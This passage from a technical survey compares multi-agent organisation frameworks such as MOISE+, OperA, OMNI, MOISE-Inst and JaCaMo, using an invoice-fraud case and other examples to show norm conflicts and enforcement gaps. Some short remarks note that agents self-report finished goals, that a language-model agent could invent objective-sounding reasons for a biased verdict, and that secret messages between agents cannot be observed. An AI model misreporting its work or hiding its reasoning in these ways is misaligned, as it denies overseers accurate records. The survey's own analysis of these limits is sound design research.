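obl(reviewer, *m*review, Any), obl(clerk, *m*pay, Any), per(clerk, *m*settle, Any)

The last item allows the clerk to start the scheme when someone approves an invoice. "Any" means that the norm applies at all times.

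This specification omits the due date and does not state the fraud rule as a norm. The time slot in an obligation covers when an agent must commit to a mission, so the clerk meets the obligation by committing on day 20, even if the supplier is never paid. The fraud rule cannot be stated as a prohibition, because MOISE+ has none. The designer also cannot withhold the reviewer's permission for the right 10 days, because the calendar periods are fixed beforehand and nobody knows when a supplier will change its bank. The rule therefore has to go into the plan, as the goal that comes before the release.

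That placement creates a risk. Suppose the reviewer confirms on day 20 that the supplier's details have not changed and marks "checked" as achieved, but the details change on day 25. When the reviewer returns to the invoice on day 26, the scheme allows a release because the earlier goal is complete. In the tutorial, a goal moves from waiting to feasible and then to satisfied or impossible, and Hübner and colleagues describe no way for a satisfied goal to return to an earlier state. The firm could therefore follow the plan correctly and still send 12,000 euros to a fraudster.

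A careful designer would merge the two goals, so that "released" means released with bank details at least 10 days old. The reviewer then has to check the details at the time of release. But in the tutorial, agents report when they have achieved a goal, so the organization still depends on the reviewer's report being accurate. The payment scene in an electronic institution gave stronger protection because software outside the agents tested the date, though this worked only if somebody had entered the change of details.

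With the merged goal, the reviewer waits until day 35 to release the payment, and the clerk pays the same day. Neither agent has violated anything. The clerk committed to its mission on time and pursued its goal as soon as the plan allowed. If the firm had declared the roles compatible and given both to one agent, that agent would have waited too. Either way, the supplier gets its money five days late, and nothing in the specification identifies the payment as late.

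The later implementation adds time limits. In Hübner's draft, the time allowed for a goal starts when the agent can first pursue it, so the clerk's time would start with the release on day 35. This is fair to the clerk, who should not be held responsible for a delay that the reviewer was right to cause, but the limit no longer matches the date on the invoice.

MOISE+ records dependencies between agents that a plain list of norms leaves out. The sequence shows that "paid" depends on "released", and the missions show that the two goals belong to different agents. Finding conflicts between agents requires this information. A program could follow the tree from the clerk's goal back to the reviewer's and flag each place where one agent's duty depends on another's decision, but in the 2002 model it would have no deadlines or prohibitions to compare.

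The goal tree is also a good place for an exception. The designer could turn the waiting period into a choice, satisfied when either the bank details are 10 days old or someone from the firm has confirmed the new account with the supplier in person. If an employee makes that visit on day 27, the reviewer can release the payment and the clerk can pay before day 30. Hübner and colleagues kept the structural and functional parts separate so that designers could make such changes easily. The roles and links stay as they are, and the designer adds a mission for the visit and an obligation for whoever is to make it.

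## OperA and OMNI, 2002 to 2005: contracts between agents and the organization

In OperA, an agent and the organization first agree on the terms of the agent's role, as a new employee and an employer do, whereas in MOISE+ and electronic institutions the agent takes the role as the designer wrote it. OperA agents can then make further contracts with one another about a shared task. Virginia Dignum developed OperA with colleagues while working at both Utrecht University and the insurer Achmea. OMNI, the Organizational Model for Normative Institutions, later combined OperA with a method for turning an organization's general principles into rules that software can check. OMNI has prohibitions, deadlines and sanctions, so a designer can fully express both norms of the invoice case.

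### Three models of one organization

*An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) divides the description of an organization into three models. The organizational model contains what the owners want: the roles, the scenes in which they interact, the norms, and a common language for messages. The paper's example is a trading society that exists to generate transactions. Sellers and buyers trade, a registrar tracks the participants, and a market master introduces sellers to buyers. A norm can apply to a role everywhere, to one scene, or to the passage between two scenes. For instance, the buyer's obligation to pay applies to the scene in which the parties settle the trade.

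The social model adds the agents, each with a social contract that states its role, how long it holds that role, on what conditions and with what sanctions. *Organizing Multiagent Systems*, by Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, illustrates this with the programme committee of a scientific conference. Anne accepts the reviewer's role as written, so her contract has no clauses. Bob negotiates a limit of three papers instead of the usual five.

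The interaction model contains the contracts that agents make with one another about a particular scene. In one example, a programme chair and the reviewers agree on what happens to papers that lack reviews at the deadline. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues explain the clause as obliging the chair to accept those papers, but the formal version only permits the chair to do so.

When a contract departs from a role, it can be unclear which takes precedence. In a second example, about organ transplants, the role of a hospital's transplant coordinator requires reporting results one day, three months and one year after delivery of the organ. One hospital's social contract changes the first two deadlines to three days and two months. If the hospital sends its first report on the second day, it complies with its contract but misses the role's one-day deadline. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues clearly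 intend the contract to replace the role's deadlines, but the contract lists only the new ones, so someone has to program the enforcement software to ignore the old ones.

### Landmarks instead of fixed protocols

A scene in OperA specifies landmarks, which are states that the interaction must reach, and in what order it must reach them, whereas a scene in an electronic institution specifies which message may follow which. Formally, a landmark is a conjunction of logical expressions that are true in a state. The conference's review scene has landmarks for assigning each paper to two reviewers before one deadline and for receiving both reviews before a later one. The chair decides how to choose the reviewers, and the reviewers decide how to do their work.

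Dignum, Vázquez-Salceda and Dignum describe landmarks in *A Model of Almost Everything* as representing families of protocols, because many sequences of actions lead to the same state. The agents choose one protocol from the family and write it into their interaction contract. Reviewers on two committees could satisfy the same scene differently, one group by agreeing to use the protocol of ConfMaster, a conference management system, and the other by exchanging reviews by email.

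The designer controls how much freedom the agents keep, since each extra landmark leaves them less to decide. A landmark for every message would amount to a fixed protocol. OMNI's designers objected that ISLANDER's fixed protocols leave agents no room for autonomous behaviour.

This freedom makes regimentation harder. AMELI can reject a message because no arc allows it, but landmarks alone rule out few of the messages agents might send between them. Someone also has to check that the protocol the agents choose reaches the landmarks. In 2005 Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues described automatic negotiation of protocols, and the tools to check them, as ongoing work. In the meantime, a designer drew the final protocol by hand in ISLANDER, using the landmarks as a guide.

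### Roles that exclude each other

OperA has three relations between roles. Implication means that an agent playing one role also plays another, so every car seller is also a seller and has all of a seller's duties. Transformation means that an agent in one role may later move into another, as when a buyer becomes a preferred client. Conflict, written *r* ⊗ *r*′, means that an agent may not play both roles at the same time. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a banker and a seller, and say that the relation defines "separation of duties", the auditors' term for keeping one person from controlling every step of a transaction.

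A conflict in this sense is an incompatibility between roles that the designer declares in advance, not a clash between norms. In OperA, an agent may hold any two roles unless the designer has declared a conflict between them. MOISE+ has the opposite default, which is safer.

On the other hand, OperA closes the gap that the accounts supervisor exposed in MOISE+. The supervisor is a sub-role of clerk and reviewer, so an agent playing it would also play both of those roles, which the conflict relation forbids. No agent can therefore fill the supervisor role, which is inconvenient but safe.

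The words "at the same time" are a weakness, because an agent could request a release as clerk, give up that role, take on the reviewer's role and grant its own request. To prevent this, the firm would need another norm about who may release which payment.

OMNI links roles by hierarchy and by dependency, where one role relies on another to achieve an objective. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues describe no counterpart to the conflict relation. They allow an agent to have several social contracts at once, one for each role. The organization treats the agent as a different individual in each role, and the agent decides how to rank the objectives it has taken on, with no guidance from OMNI if its roles clash.

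### Violations and the duties that clear them

A language for contracts must distinguish what an agent is obliged to do from what it does, so that it can describe a buyer who must pay but defaults. Dignum and colleagues use a logic of branching time, in which each state of the world may lead to several possible futures, and add three elements to it.

An obligation O*ₐφ* means that agent *a* must see to it that *φ* holds. The obligation specifies a result that others can observe, such as the seller having the money, because the organization cannot see how the agent achieves it. If *a* fails, the marker viol(*a*, *φ*) becomes true. A sanction is a further obligation, and fulfilling it removes the marker.

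In their example, a seller has agreed to sell a bicycle for 500 euros. The contract has four clauses:

1. The seller must deliver the bicycle within two days.
2. Once the buyer has the bicycle, the buyer must pay 500 euros within one day.
3. If the seller violates the first duty, the exchange is off.
4. If the buyer violates the second duty, the buyer must pay 510 euros.

Suppose the seller delivers on time and the buyer misses the payment date. The buyer is then in violation and owes 510 euros. Paying this clears the violation and completes the contract. If the buyer does not pay it, no clause applies. Dignum and colleagues accept such gaps because contracts need not cover every case, and they suggest that the society's own norms could provide for expelling the buyer. A seller who fails to deliver incurs no further duty, so the seller cannot clear the violation under the contract.

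The parties can also appoint a third agent to monitor the contract and apply its sanctions. If they distrust each other from the start, they can reach the same landmarks through a trusted intermediary, which holds the bicycle until the buyer has paid.

### From a statute to a procedure

OperA's contracts need norms that are precise enough to check, but real regulations rarely are. In *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour*, Vázquez-Salceda cites a Spanish rule that the national transplant organization must provide for an "appropriate" distribution of organs. Legislators keep such terms vague so that the law can stay the same while practice changes. Translating the words directly into logic does not help. A designer could write the ban on age discrimination as F(discriminate(*x*, *y*, age)), where F means "forbidden", but agents are very unlikely to have an action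 called "discriminate", so the ban would never apply to anything they did.

HARMONIA, which Vázquez-Salceda presented in a doctoral thesis, addresses this by refining regulations in stages. It covered only norms, while OperA supplied the roles, scenes and contracts that HARMONIA lacked. OMNI joins the two and adds an account of the vocabulary used at each stage. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues begin with the statutes of the International Foundation for Multiagent Systems, a non-profit body that runs conferences:

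| Level | Conference example |
|---|---|
| Value | The foundation values sharing information |
| Abstract norm | The foundation must disseminate research |
| Concrete norms | The foundation must organize a seminar and have the papers reviewed; a reviewer must review each assigned paper by its deadline |
| Rule | If a reviewer has not reviewed an assigned paper when the deadline passes, violation V4 occurs |
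| Procedure | The chair and reviewers follow an agreed protocol |

The step from norm to rule follows a fixed pattern. [*a*]*V* means that *V* always holds after someone does *a*. A prohibition of *a* becomes [*a*]*V*, so doing *a* leads to a violation. An obligation to do *a* becomes [¬*a*]*V*, so not doing *a* leads to one. An obligation to do *a* before *b* becomes

¬done(*a*) → [*b*]*V*

If nobody has done *a*, a violation occurs as soon as *b* happens. For a deadline, *b* is the passing of the date.

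The earlier steps depend on the designer's judgement, such as deciding that disseminating research means organizing a seminar, or that submitting a paper means sending it by email or post. OMNI records these decisions but does not show that they are right. Reviewing may not even serve the value of sharing information, since reviewers also reject papers.

The record is still useful because it links every procedure to the norm behind it. When a regulation changes, the designer can follow the links from the affected norms to the procedures that need rewriting. An agent can also follow them from a procedure back to its norm. If a protocol puts step A before step B and A is unusually late, a capable agent can check whether any norm requires that order. If none does, it can do B first, which breaks the protocol but no norm, whereas an agent in a scene run by AMELI could not do this.

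### A reviewer with two duties

The rule for late reviews needs a response attached to it. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues define V4 in four parts:

| Part | Violation V4 |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The reviewer received the paper, has not reviewed it, and the deadline has passed |
| Sanction | Remove the reviewer from the programme committee |
| Side effects | Find a new reviewer and assign the paper again with a new deadline |
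| Enforcing roles | Organizer and session chair |

Separating the sanction from the side effects is useful because punishing a late reviewer does not get the paper reviewed. The sanction differs from the one in the bicycle contract, where the buyer had a duty to pay 510 euros and doing so cleared the violation. Here the organizers remove the reviewer from the committee, which does not clear the violation.

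The published role also contains a norm conflict. Its two conditional norms are:

- If a reviewer has received a paper, the reviewer must review it before the deadline.
- If a reviewer has received a paper and its author is a direct colleague, the reviewer must refuse to review it before the next day is over.

The first norm makes no exception for colleagues, so a reviewer who receives a colleague's paper has a duty both to review it and to refuse it. Reviewing the paper without refusing it leads to violation V5, which the role attaches to the second norm. If the reviewer refuses instead, all three preconditions of violation V4 are true once the deadline passes, because the reviewer received the paper and did not review it. Software that applied the definition literally would then remove the reviewer from the committee for following the conflict-of-interest rule.

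The two formulas do not strictly contradict each other, because the role description allows a reviewer to refuse a paper today and review it next week. This would satisfy both rules but make no sense. A program could find the conflict only if it had a rule that refusing a paper rules out reviewing it. A simple fix is to apply the first norm and V4 only when the author is not a direct colleague. The organizers should also reassign the paper as soon as the reviewer refuses it, because V4's side effects apply only after the deadline.

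This is a teaching example, and a human chair would never apply it literally. But specialists in norms wrote it, and the same two duties appear in both OMNI papers. The role has only three norms, while a firm's purchasing policy may have hundreds. OMNI requires the norms of a group of roles to be consistent with the norms of each role in it, but Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues give no procedure for testing this. In a later paper, *Norm Contextualization*, Jiang, Aldewereld and colleagues, including Virginia Dignum, observe that most frameworks evaluate norms independently, which makes it difficult to assess their combined effects.

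### Norms that no one can observe

The third norm obliges the reviewer to understand English. The role description has no rule or violation for it, and it is hard to see what event such a rule could refer to. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues discuss a more important example, the norm that reviewers must judge a paper on its quality, not on personal considerations. This norm is clear, but an organization cannot observe why an agent reaches a decision. They propose adding a requirement that the organization can check, such as making reviewers give objective reasons for each verdict.

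The substitute is weaker than the norm it replaces, because a biased reviewer can find objective faults in a rival's paper and overlook the same faults in a friend's. A language-model agent could produce plausible reasons for either verdict in seconds. A second reader can still examine the written reasons, which may reveal a pattern of bias over many decisions.

In *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum sort norms by how easily an institution can check them. Software can check some norms at any moment, such as whether a user has the access rights needed to appoint another user. Others need extra resources. To enforce a rule that buyers must bid before leaving an auction house, the platform can keep a list of each buyer's bids, which is much faster than searching the logs of every round. Deadlines also need extra resources, and the paper proposes a central clock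 that signals when a deadline passes, so the enforcing agents don't have to keep checking the time.

Some checks are possible but take too much time or too many resources to run constantly. The institution can run them when the system is not busy, on a schedule or at random, like security searches of airline passengers. Other checks need information that the software lacks, as with a duty to correct false entries in a police register, so it has to pass them to a person who can find out. The institution cannot observe some events at all, such as an agent's reasoning or a secret message between two auctioneers, and can only look for signs of them.

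A firm can use the classification to test its own policies. Before writing "the agent must consider each supplier fairly" into a role, the firm can ask which event would violate the rule and who would notice. If there is no answer, the rule may still influence an agent that reads it, but the firm cannot enforce it.

### What OperettA checks

OperettA is a graphical editor for OperA models. *OperettA* (Okouya and Dignum, 2008) presents a prototype with three kinds of check, including syntax and structural checks. Syntax checks reject, for example, two roles with the same name. Structural checks look for missing connections. If two roles cooperate in a scene without any dependency between them, the tool advises the designer to add one.

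The third kind of check concerns norms. OperettA warns of a possible inconsistency if a role has the objective of buying food and a norm that forbids spending money. Buying and spending are different actions, so the tool has to relate them and not just compare names. ISLANDER's checks did not do this. Okouya and Dignum write that the analysis did not yet cover violations or different interpretations of a norm. Their example involves an objective and a norm of the same role, and they do not describe comparing the norms of two roles.

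*OWL Formal Ontology for the Social Structure in the OperA Meta-model*, Tuo's 2014 master's thesis at Delft, reports that the version of the OperA tool then in use allowed two elements to share a name and an objective to be its own sub-objective. Tuo attributes these problems partly to the tool's storage format, which carried too little meaning for a program to reason about a model's consistency. Tuo also found OperA's contract logic hard to reason with. The logic can express a great deal, but a designer with an ordinary set of policies needs a tool that can find mistakes in them.

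### The invoice case under contract

The designer would declare clerk ⊗ reviewer and set landmarks for an approved, a released and a paid invoice. In OMNI's notation, slightly simplified, the two norms are:

approved(invoice) → O_clerk(pay(invoice) < day 30)

changed_within_10_days(bank details) → F_reviewer(release(invoice))

The corresponding rules create a late-payment violation if day 30 passes without payment, and a fraud-rule violation if the reviewer releases money too soon.

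The supplier changes its bank details on day 25, and the reviewer refuses the release. When day 30 passes, the organization registers the late payment as a violation by the clerk, whereas AMELI and MOISE+ would have treated the clerk as having complied. But the clerk could have prevented the violation only by obtaining the release before day 25.

The consequence depends on how the designer defined the violation. A definition modelled on V4 would dismiss the clerk and give the invoice to a new clerk, who would get the same refusal. One modelled on the bicycle contract would require the clerk to pay the invoice plus a late fee within a day. The clerk would break this second duty too, because the reviewer cannot release anything until day 35. A designer who had foreseen the conflict would leave the sanction empty, have the finance manager inform the supplier as a side effect, and require payment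 within a day of the release.

An interaction contract could make the conflict rarer by requiring the clerk to request a release within a day of approval and the reviewer to answer within another day. If an invoice is approved on day 20, the firm can then pay it by day 22, before the supplier changes anything. The contract does not help if the change comes first.

The clerk's social contract could also exempt it from sanctions for delays that the reviewer causes. An outside bookkeeping company that supplied the clerk's agent would probably insist on such a clause. If the firm runs both agents itself, it has nobody to bargain with, and the exemption is a correction to the role. The firm should then put it in the role description, where it will also cover the next clerk. The contract is still useful as a record of which agent holds which role, until when and with what exceptions, especially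 if the firm often replaces the model behind an agent.

OMNI offers designers three templates for coordination, which do indicate who should settle a dispute. In a market, the parties bargain and can go to court. In a network, they rely on reciprocity and reputation, and in a hierarchy, a supervisor decides. An accounts department is a hierarchy, so the question of the unpaid invoice would go to a manager. By following the links from procedure to norm to value, the manager might find that the due date serves fair treatment of suppliers and the fraud rule protects the firm's money. But OMNI's statutes list an organization's values without ranking them, so the manager would still have to decide which matters more.

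## Sanctions, priorities and runtime enforcement in MOISE, 2005 to 2019

OMNI left a manager to decide whether the due date or the fraud rule matters more. MOISE-Inst, a 2005 extension of MOISE+, lets the designer decide in advance by giving each norm a numerical priority. It also adds prohibitions and sanctions. The main MOISE software has no numerical priorities. It translates an organization into a small program of norms, which blocks some violations and responds to others.

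### A quiz game that viewers can cheat in

Gâteau, Khadraoui and colleagues (2005) designed the *MoiseInst* model for an interactive television quiz, part of a European project called Jules Verne. A team of viewers at home plays against a team in the studio. Each viewer controls an avatar, a software agent that answers for them. The viewers don't know one another and may not care about playing as a team, and any of them can answer out of turn. The designers kept this freedom but penalized its use. A correct answer out of turn earns fewer points than usual, and a wrong one loses points.

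The viewers' team has a chief and specialists in history, geography, sport and science. Four avatars fill these five roles, so one specialist is also the chief. In the first round, anyone on the team can answer. In the second, only the specialist in the question's subject can answer, and in the third, only the chief can.

The calendar periods of MOISE+ don't suit such rules, because nobody knows beforehand when a round will end. MOISE-Inst therefore adds contexts, which are states of the whole organization, and events that move the organization between them. Avatars join their team in the context "Begin", play in "Game" and leave in "End". Within "Game", one of the three rounds is always in progress, and it is either the team's turn or its opponents'. A norm attached to "Game" applies in every round, while a norm attached to "Round 2" applies only during that round.

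### Norms with a supervisor and a sanction

In 2007 Gâteau and Boissier, in *Normative Multi-Agent Organizations*, gave the norms of MOISE-Inst this form:

*φ* → *op*(context, issuer, bearer, mission, sanction, weight, *tc*)

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *φ* | A condition, such as the team having a free place |
| *op* | Obligation (O), permission (P) or prohibition (F) |
| Context | The context in which the norm is active |
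| Issuer | The role that checks whether the bearer complies |
| Bearer | The role or group that the norm binds |
| Mission | What the bearer must, may or must not do |
| Sanction | Another norm, which applies after a violation |
| Weight | The norm's priority, with 1 the highest |
| *tc* | A deadline or period; by default, the end of the context |

An agent in MOISE-Inst may do anything that no norm forbids, whereas in MOISE+ it may commit only to missions that its role permits. If the designer forgets to specify whether the clerk may edit supplier records, the clerk may therefore edit them in MOISE-Inst but not in MOISE+.

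A sanction is an ordinary norm that applies when someone has violated another norm. During the game, norm N03 forbids newcomers to join a team, and N17 obliges the game master to eject anyone who does. Writing sanctions this way makes clear who has to carry them out. It also means that the game master can violate N17, which has no sanction of its own.

The method depends on correct cross-references between norms. In the version of the game in Gâteau's 2006 paper, *Using a normative organisational model to specify and manage an institution*, the condition of N17 refers to N02, the duty to leave the team after the game, instead of N03. Software that applied the table literally would not eject an intruder.

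### A general ban and its exceptions

One norm forbids the team to answer questions at any time during the game, while others let particular roles answer in particular rounds. In 2005, Gâteau and colleagues gave the ban weight 2 and these exceptions weight 1, and the norm with the lower weight prevails when two conflict. When a history question comes up in the second round, the history specialist is subject to both the ban and an exception, and can therefore answer it. The specialist still cannot answer questions about sport.

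In the 2005 version, the exceptions were duties to answer within a time limit, while Gâteau and Boissier describe them as permissions. A specialist who was only permitted to answer could comply with every norm by staying silent, but one with a duty to answer would have to violate either that duty or the ban. The weights therefore matter more in the 2005 version.

Designers have to notice the conflicts themselves. Gâteau acknowledges that the model offers no way to check whether norms are coherent. The 2006 paper identifies four conflicting pairs and settles them by lowering the priority of N09 and N14, with this result:

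| Norm | When it applies | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| N15: the team must not answer | Opponents' turn | 1 |
| N08: the team must not answer | Whole game | 1 |
| N09: the team must answer every question | Round 1 | 2 |
| N11 to N13: the history, geography and sport specialists must answer questions on their subjects | Round 2 | 1 |
| N14: the science specialist must answer science questions | Round 2 | 2 |
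| N10: the chief must answer every question | Round 3 | 1 |

The change works for the opponents' turn, when the ban in N15 now outranks the duty to answer in N09. But the general ban in N08 also has weight 1, so it outranks N09 too. Under these weights, nobody on the team may answer in the first round, even on the team's own turn. In the second round, the general ban outranks the science specialist's duty and ties with the other three specialists' duties. In the third, it ties with the chief's duty.

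Three levels would fix this: weight 1 for the ban during the opponents' turn, 2 for all the duties to answer, and 3 for the general ban. The mistake is easy to make because a weight ranks a norm against every other norm, so changing it to settle one conflict can cause another to be resolved wrongly.

Weights also don't resolve conflicts between norms of equal weight. According to Gâteau and colleagues, an agent bound by two such norms has to decide by its own priorities, perhaps by looking at the sanctions. Gâteau and Boissier conceded in a footnote that the weight is unsatisfactory in this case, but they considered it sufficient for their game and left the problem to future work.

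### Supervisors with norms of their own

SYNAI, the software that runs these organizations, consists of supervisor agents. Separate supervisors track roles, goals, contexts and norms, and a manager coordinates them. Each avatar interacts with them through a wrapper, much as an agent in AMELI interacts with the institution through its governor. The designer only has to name "Supervisor" as the issuer of a norm, and SYNAI assigns the norm to a particular supervisor.

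When the context changes, SYNAI can switch at runtime from correcting violations to blocking them. In either case, the manager applies the sanction and then notifies the supervisor that reported the violation that the case is closed. A firm could use this to tolerate small departures from its payment rules in normal weeks and block them all when it suspects fraud.

Gâteau and Boissier wrote the supervisors' own duties in MOISE-Inst, including a duty to detect violations in every context. Anyone who can read the game's rules can therefore also read the rules for its supervisors. But the supervisor role issues these norms too, so no outsider checks that the supervisors comply.

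### The invoice case with weights

MOISE-Inst can express both norms of the invoice case. Slightly simplified, they read:

N1: approved(invoice) → O(supervisor, clerk, pay, N3, 2, by day 30)

N2: changed_within_10_days(bank details) → F(supervisor, reviewer, release, N4, 1)

N3 is the sanction for late payment, and N4 is the sanction for early release. The 10-day period belongs in the condition of N2 rather than in a context, because contexts apply to the whole organization. A context called "details under review" would stop payments to every supplier whenever one of them changed its bank.

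Suppose one agent holds both roles and has not paid by day 25, when the supplier changes its details. The fraud rule has weight 1 and takes precedence over the duty to pay, which has weight 2, so the agent waits until day 35. The payment is as late as under the earlier frameworks, but now somebody has decided, in writing, that the fraud rule matters more.

It is less clear what happens to the duty that loses. Gâteau describes lowering a norm's priority as a way to abrogate it, which suggests that the duty lapses. But N3 applies whenever someone has violated N1, and a missed deadline is a violation. To be safe, the designer should add a condition to N3 that the fraud rule was not blocking the payment.

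Weights can also make finer distinctions than the ranking of missions in MOISE+. A firm that wants to keep its lights on could choose these:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Pay an electricity invoice by its due date | 1 |
| Do not release money within 10 days of a change of bank details | 2 |
| Pay any other invoice by its due date | 3 |

This ranking is easy to write and probably unwise, since a fraudster who learned of it would pose as the electricity company.

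Suppose that the finance department gives the due date weight 1 because late payments damage the firm's credit, and the risk department gives the fraud rule weight 1 because fraud is expensive. Each choice is reasonable, but together they produce a tie. The agent may then compare sanctions. If it loses 1 point for a late payment and 50 for an early release, it will wait. If the finance department raises the penalty for lateness to 60, the agent will release the money, and the department will have changed the outcome of a conflict it may not have known about.

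The weights settle this conflict only if one agent both requests and releases payments. Gâteau and Boissier introduced them for an agent bound by two contradictory norms. When two agents hold the roles, the clerk has only the duty and the reviewer has only the prohibition, so the weights have no effect even if they are unequal. N3 still applies to the clerk when the payment is late.

### An organization translated into a program

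The main MOISE software did not include the weights. Hübner's 2013 specification describes release 0.7 and excludes variants published only in papers. Its norms are unweighted obligations and permissions, with no explicit prohibitions. Preference among missions was also still on the to-do list, so designers had no built-in way to rank two duties.

The software translates an organization's roles, groups and schemes into a simpler language of facts, rules and norms. Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2010) explain in *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations* that designers and agents can still think in terms of roles and goals, while the platform only has to interpret the simpler language. The translation also gives the original model a precise meaning, although they note that it does not cover every element.

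A norm in the translated program has one of two consequences. It can make an action fail, or it can create an obligation with a deadline. Hübner's example is a group that writes a paper, with exactly one editor and up to five writers. The norm that limits the number of editors is, in simplified form:

players(editor) > 1 → fail

Suppose Ana is the editor and Bruno tries to take the same role. The group would then have two editors, so the condition is true and the platform refuses the change.

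The norm that makes agents work towards their goals creates an obligation:

committed(*a*, *m*) ∧ *g* ∈ *m* ∧ enabled(*g*) ∧ ¬satisfied(*g*) → obligation(*a*, achieve *g*, now + *D*)

If agent *a* has committed to mission *m*, it must achieve each open, unachieved goal *g* in *m* within time *D*. The scheme must also have enough agents for every mission. For example, a writer's goal of writing the sections opens when the editor has finished the title, abstract and section headings, and the writer then has seven days to finish them.

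If the seven days pass without the sections, another norm obliges the editor to commit to a sanctioning mission within three hours, but the generated program allows a year to apply the sanction. The editor also has goals with one-day deadlines and, as the group's only editor, is obliged to sanction itself if it misses one. A firm that used this pattern would need a separate role for responding to violations.

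Blocking is the default for structural properties, such as the maximum number of agents in a role and the compatibility of roles. The translation produces a norm that ends in failure unless the designer writes a norm about the property, in which case it produces an obligation. In the paper-writing group, for example, an agent can take two incompatible roles, and the editor is then obliged to commit to the sanctioning mission within 30 minutes.

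A careful designer could weaken the separation of roles by accident. To stress that no clerk may also review payments, the designer might add a norm about it to the specification. The norm would replace the barrier with a manager's duty to respond after a clerk has done so.

Failure is also the default when an agent misses the deadline for a goal. This makes little sense, because software cannot stop a deadline from passing. A firm that cares about late payments has to write a norm that assigns someone to deal with them.

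The translated program also changes which agent is late in the invoice case. Suppose a manager approves the invoice on day 20, both agents commit at once, and the specification allows 10 days for the release. The reviewer must release the money by day 30, but the fraud rule forbids this from day 25. The clerk's time starts only when the money is released on day 35, so the reviewer is in violation and the clerk is not. This is fair if the reviewer did nothing from day 20 to day 24, but it would be unfair if the supplier had changed its details on the day of the approval.

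### Boards, judges and JaCaMo

A sanction that follows automatically from a missed deadline cannot take such differences into account. *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations* (Boissier and Hübner, 2009) leaves room for judgement by dividing the work between agents and artifacts, which are shared tools that agents can operate and observe but that make no decisions of their own. Boissier and Hübner objected to a separate layer of management software because it gave the agents working in an organization no part in running it.

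Their artifacts are boards. A group board records who holds which role and blocks role adoptions that would break the compatibility rules. A scheme board shows which goals are waiting, possible or achieved. A normative board shows whether each norm is inactive, active, fulfilled or unfulfilled, but it does not impose sanctions. Agents read the board, decide whether an unfulfilled norm is a violation, and choose a response. In the invoice case, a finance manager's agent would see the missed release on the normative board, look up when the supplier changed its details, and excuse the reviewer.

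Another board publishes scores that may affect an agent's reputation. One of them, obedience, is the number of obligatory goals an agent has achieved divided by the number it was obliged to achieve. A reviewer that made 19 of 20 releases on time would score 0.95. The formula does not account for why an agent missed a goal, so a reviewer that withheld the last release to prevent fraud gets the same score as one that forgot it.

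Boissier and Hübner built the boards with CArtAgO, a system for programming artifacts, and connected them to Jason, a language for programming agents. JaCaMo, named after its three components, combines Jason, CArtAgO and MOISE in one platform. The Moise project's publication list gives 2013 as the date of the main JaCaMo paper, by Boissier, Bordini, Hübner, Ricci and Santi.

In a JaCaMo version of the accounts department, the clerk's agent would be a Jason program, the payment system would be an artifact, and a MOISE specification would define the roles and missions. The clerk's agent would read on a board that it must pay an invoice, choose one of its plans, and use the payment artifact. The firm could replace the clerk's program without changing the other two parts. It could also link the payment artifact to the boards, so that the artifact rejects a payment from any agent that does not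 hold the clerk's role.

The boards still rely on agents to report their own goals as achieved, so a board can show that the clerk has paid even if no money has been transferred.

### What an event counts as

A situated artificial institution bases its norms on observed events. It draws on the philosopher John Searle's argument that physical facts count as social ones within an institution, as when a fence counts as the boundary of a private property. In *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, de Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019) write each "counts-as" rule as ⟨*x*, *y*, *t*, *m*⟩, meaning that *x* counts as *y* when the event *t* has happened and while the condition *m* holds.

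In an auction, for example, raising a hand or typing a number into a device counts as a bid. The agent with the highest bid counts as the winner. A norm obliges the winner to pay, and a bank transfer counts as payment. The norm refers only to winners and payments, so it stays the same if the auction house changes its devices or its bank. *Situated artificial institutions* describes this stability as one of the model's aims, along with keeping norms consistent with their surroundings and letting different kinds of norms share one interpretation of events.

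How the terms in norms are interpreted can matter more than the norms themselves. *Supporting flexible regulation of crisis management by means of situated artificial institution* (de Brito, Thévin and colleagues, 2016) presents a prototype for coordinating evacuations. The mayor is responsible for evacuating secure zones and the firefighters for insecure ones, and only one group may manage an evacuation at a time. Both call a zone secure only during the early, preventive phase of the crisis, but the mayor also requires the number of inhabitants to be below a threshold, while the firefighters require that there be no electrical risk.

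| Zone in the preventive phase | Mayor's view | Firefighters' view | Who evacuates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many inhabitants, no electrical risk | Insecure | Secure | Nobody |
| Few inhabitants, electrical risk | Secure | Insecure | Both |

De Brito and colleagues discuss the crowded zone, and the other row follows from the same definitions. A program that compared the norms would detect no problem, because the norms divide the zones cleanly between the two groups. The remedy is to change the rules for what counts as a secure zone, not the norms.

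The 2019 model also gives a norm more stages than fulfilled and unfulfilled. Following earlier work by Panagiotidi and colleagues, it specifies for each norm the agent, the condition that activates the norm, the condition the agent must maintain, the condition that ends the norm, a repair and a timeout. For example, a driver must not cross a red light while driving. A driver who does so can repair the violation by paying a fine before the timeout. If the fine is still unpaid by then, the norm has permanently failed.

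This structure suits the invoice case. The clerk's duty would start when the invoice is approved and end when it is paid. If day 30 passed without payment, the clerk would be in violation but could repair this by paying the invoice and a late fee by day 45. The later deadline leaves enough time even if the supplier changes its bank details on day 30, because the waiting period would then end on day 40.

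Rules that define what an event counts as would also help with the fraud norm, which works only if the system knows that a supplier's bank details have changed. The firm could specify that an email, a web form or a new account number on an invoice counts as a change of bank details. If fraudsters found another route, the firm would add another such rule and leave the norm unchanged.

A firm might use such a rule to remove the conflict by deciding that, during the 10 days, a transfer into a blocked account counts as payment. The clerk could then meet the due date on day 30 while the reviewer kept the money away from the new bank account, and both would comply with their norms. But the supplier would still be waiting for 12,000 euros, and its contract with the firm probably defines payment differently. The rule would settle the matter only if the supplier had agreed to it.

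## Finding and settling norm conflicts, 1995 to 2009

The weights in MOISE-Inst help only after a designer has noticed that two norms conflict. Other researchers wanted a program to find the conflicts. *Solving Normative Conflicts by Merging Roles* (Cholvy and Cuppens, 1995) looks for conflicts among the norms of a person who holds several roles, and settles them by ranking the roles. From 2007, a group centred on the University of Aberdeen compared norms pair by pair and settled each conflict by narrowing one of the two norms.

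### Ranking the roles of one person

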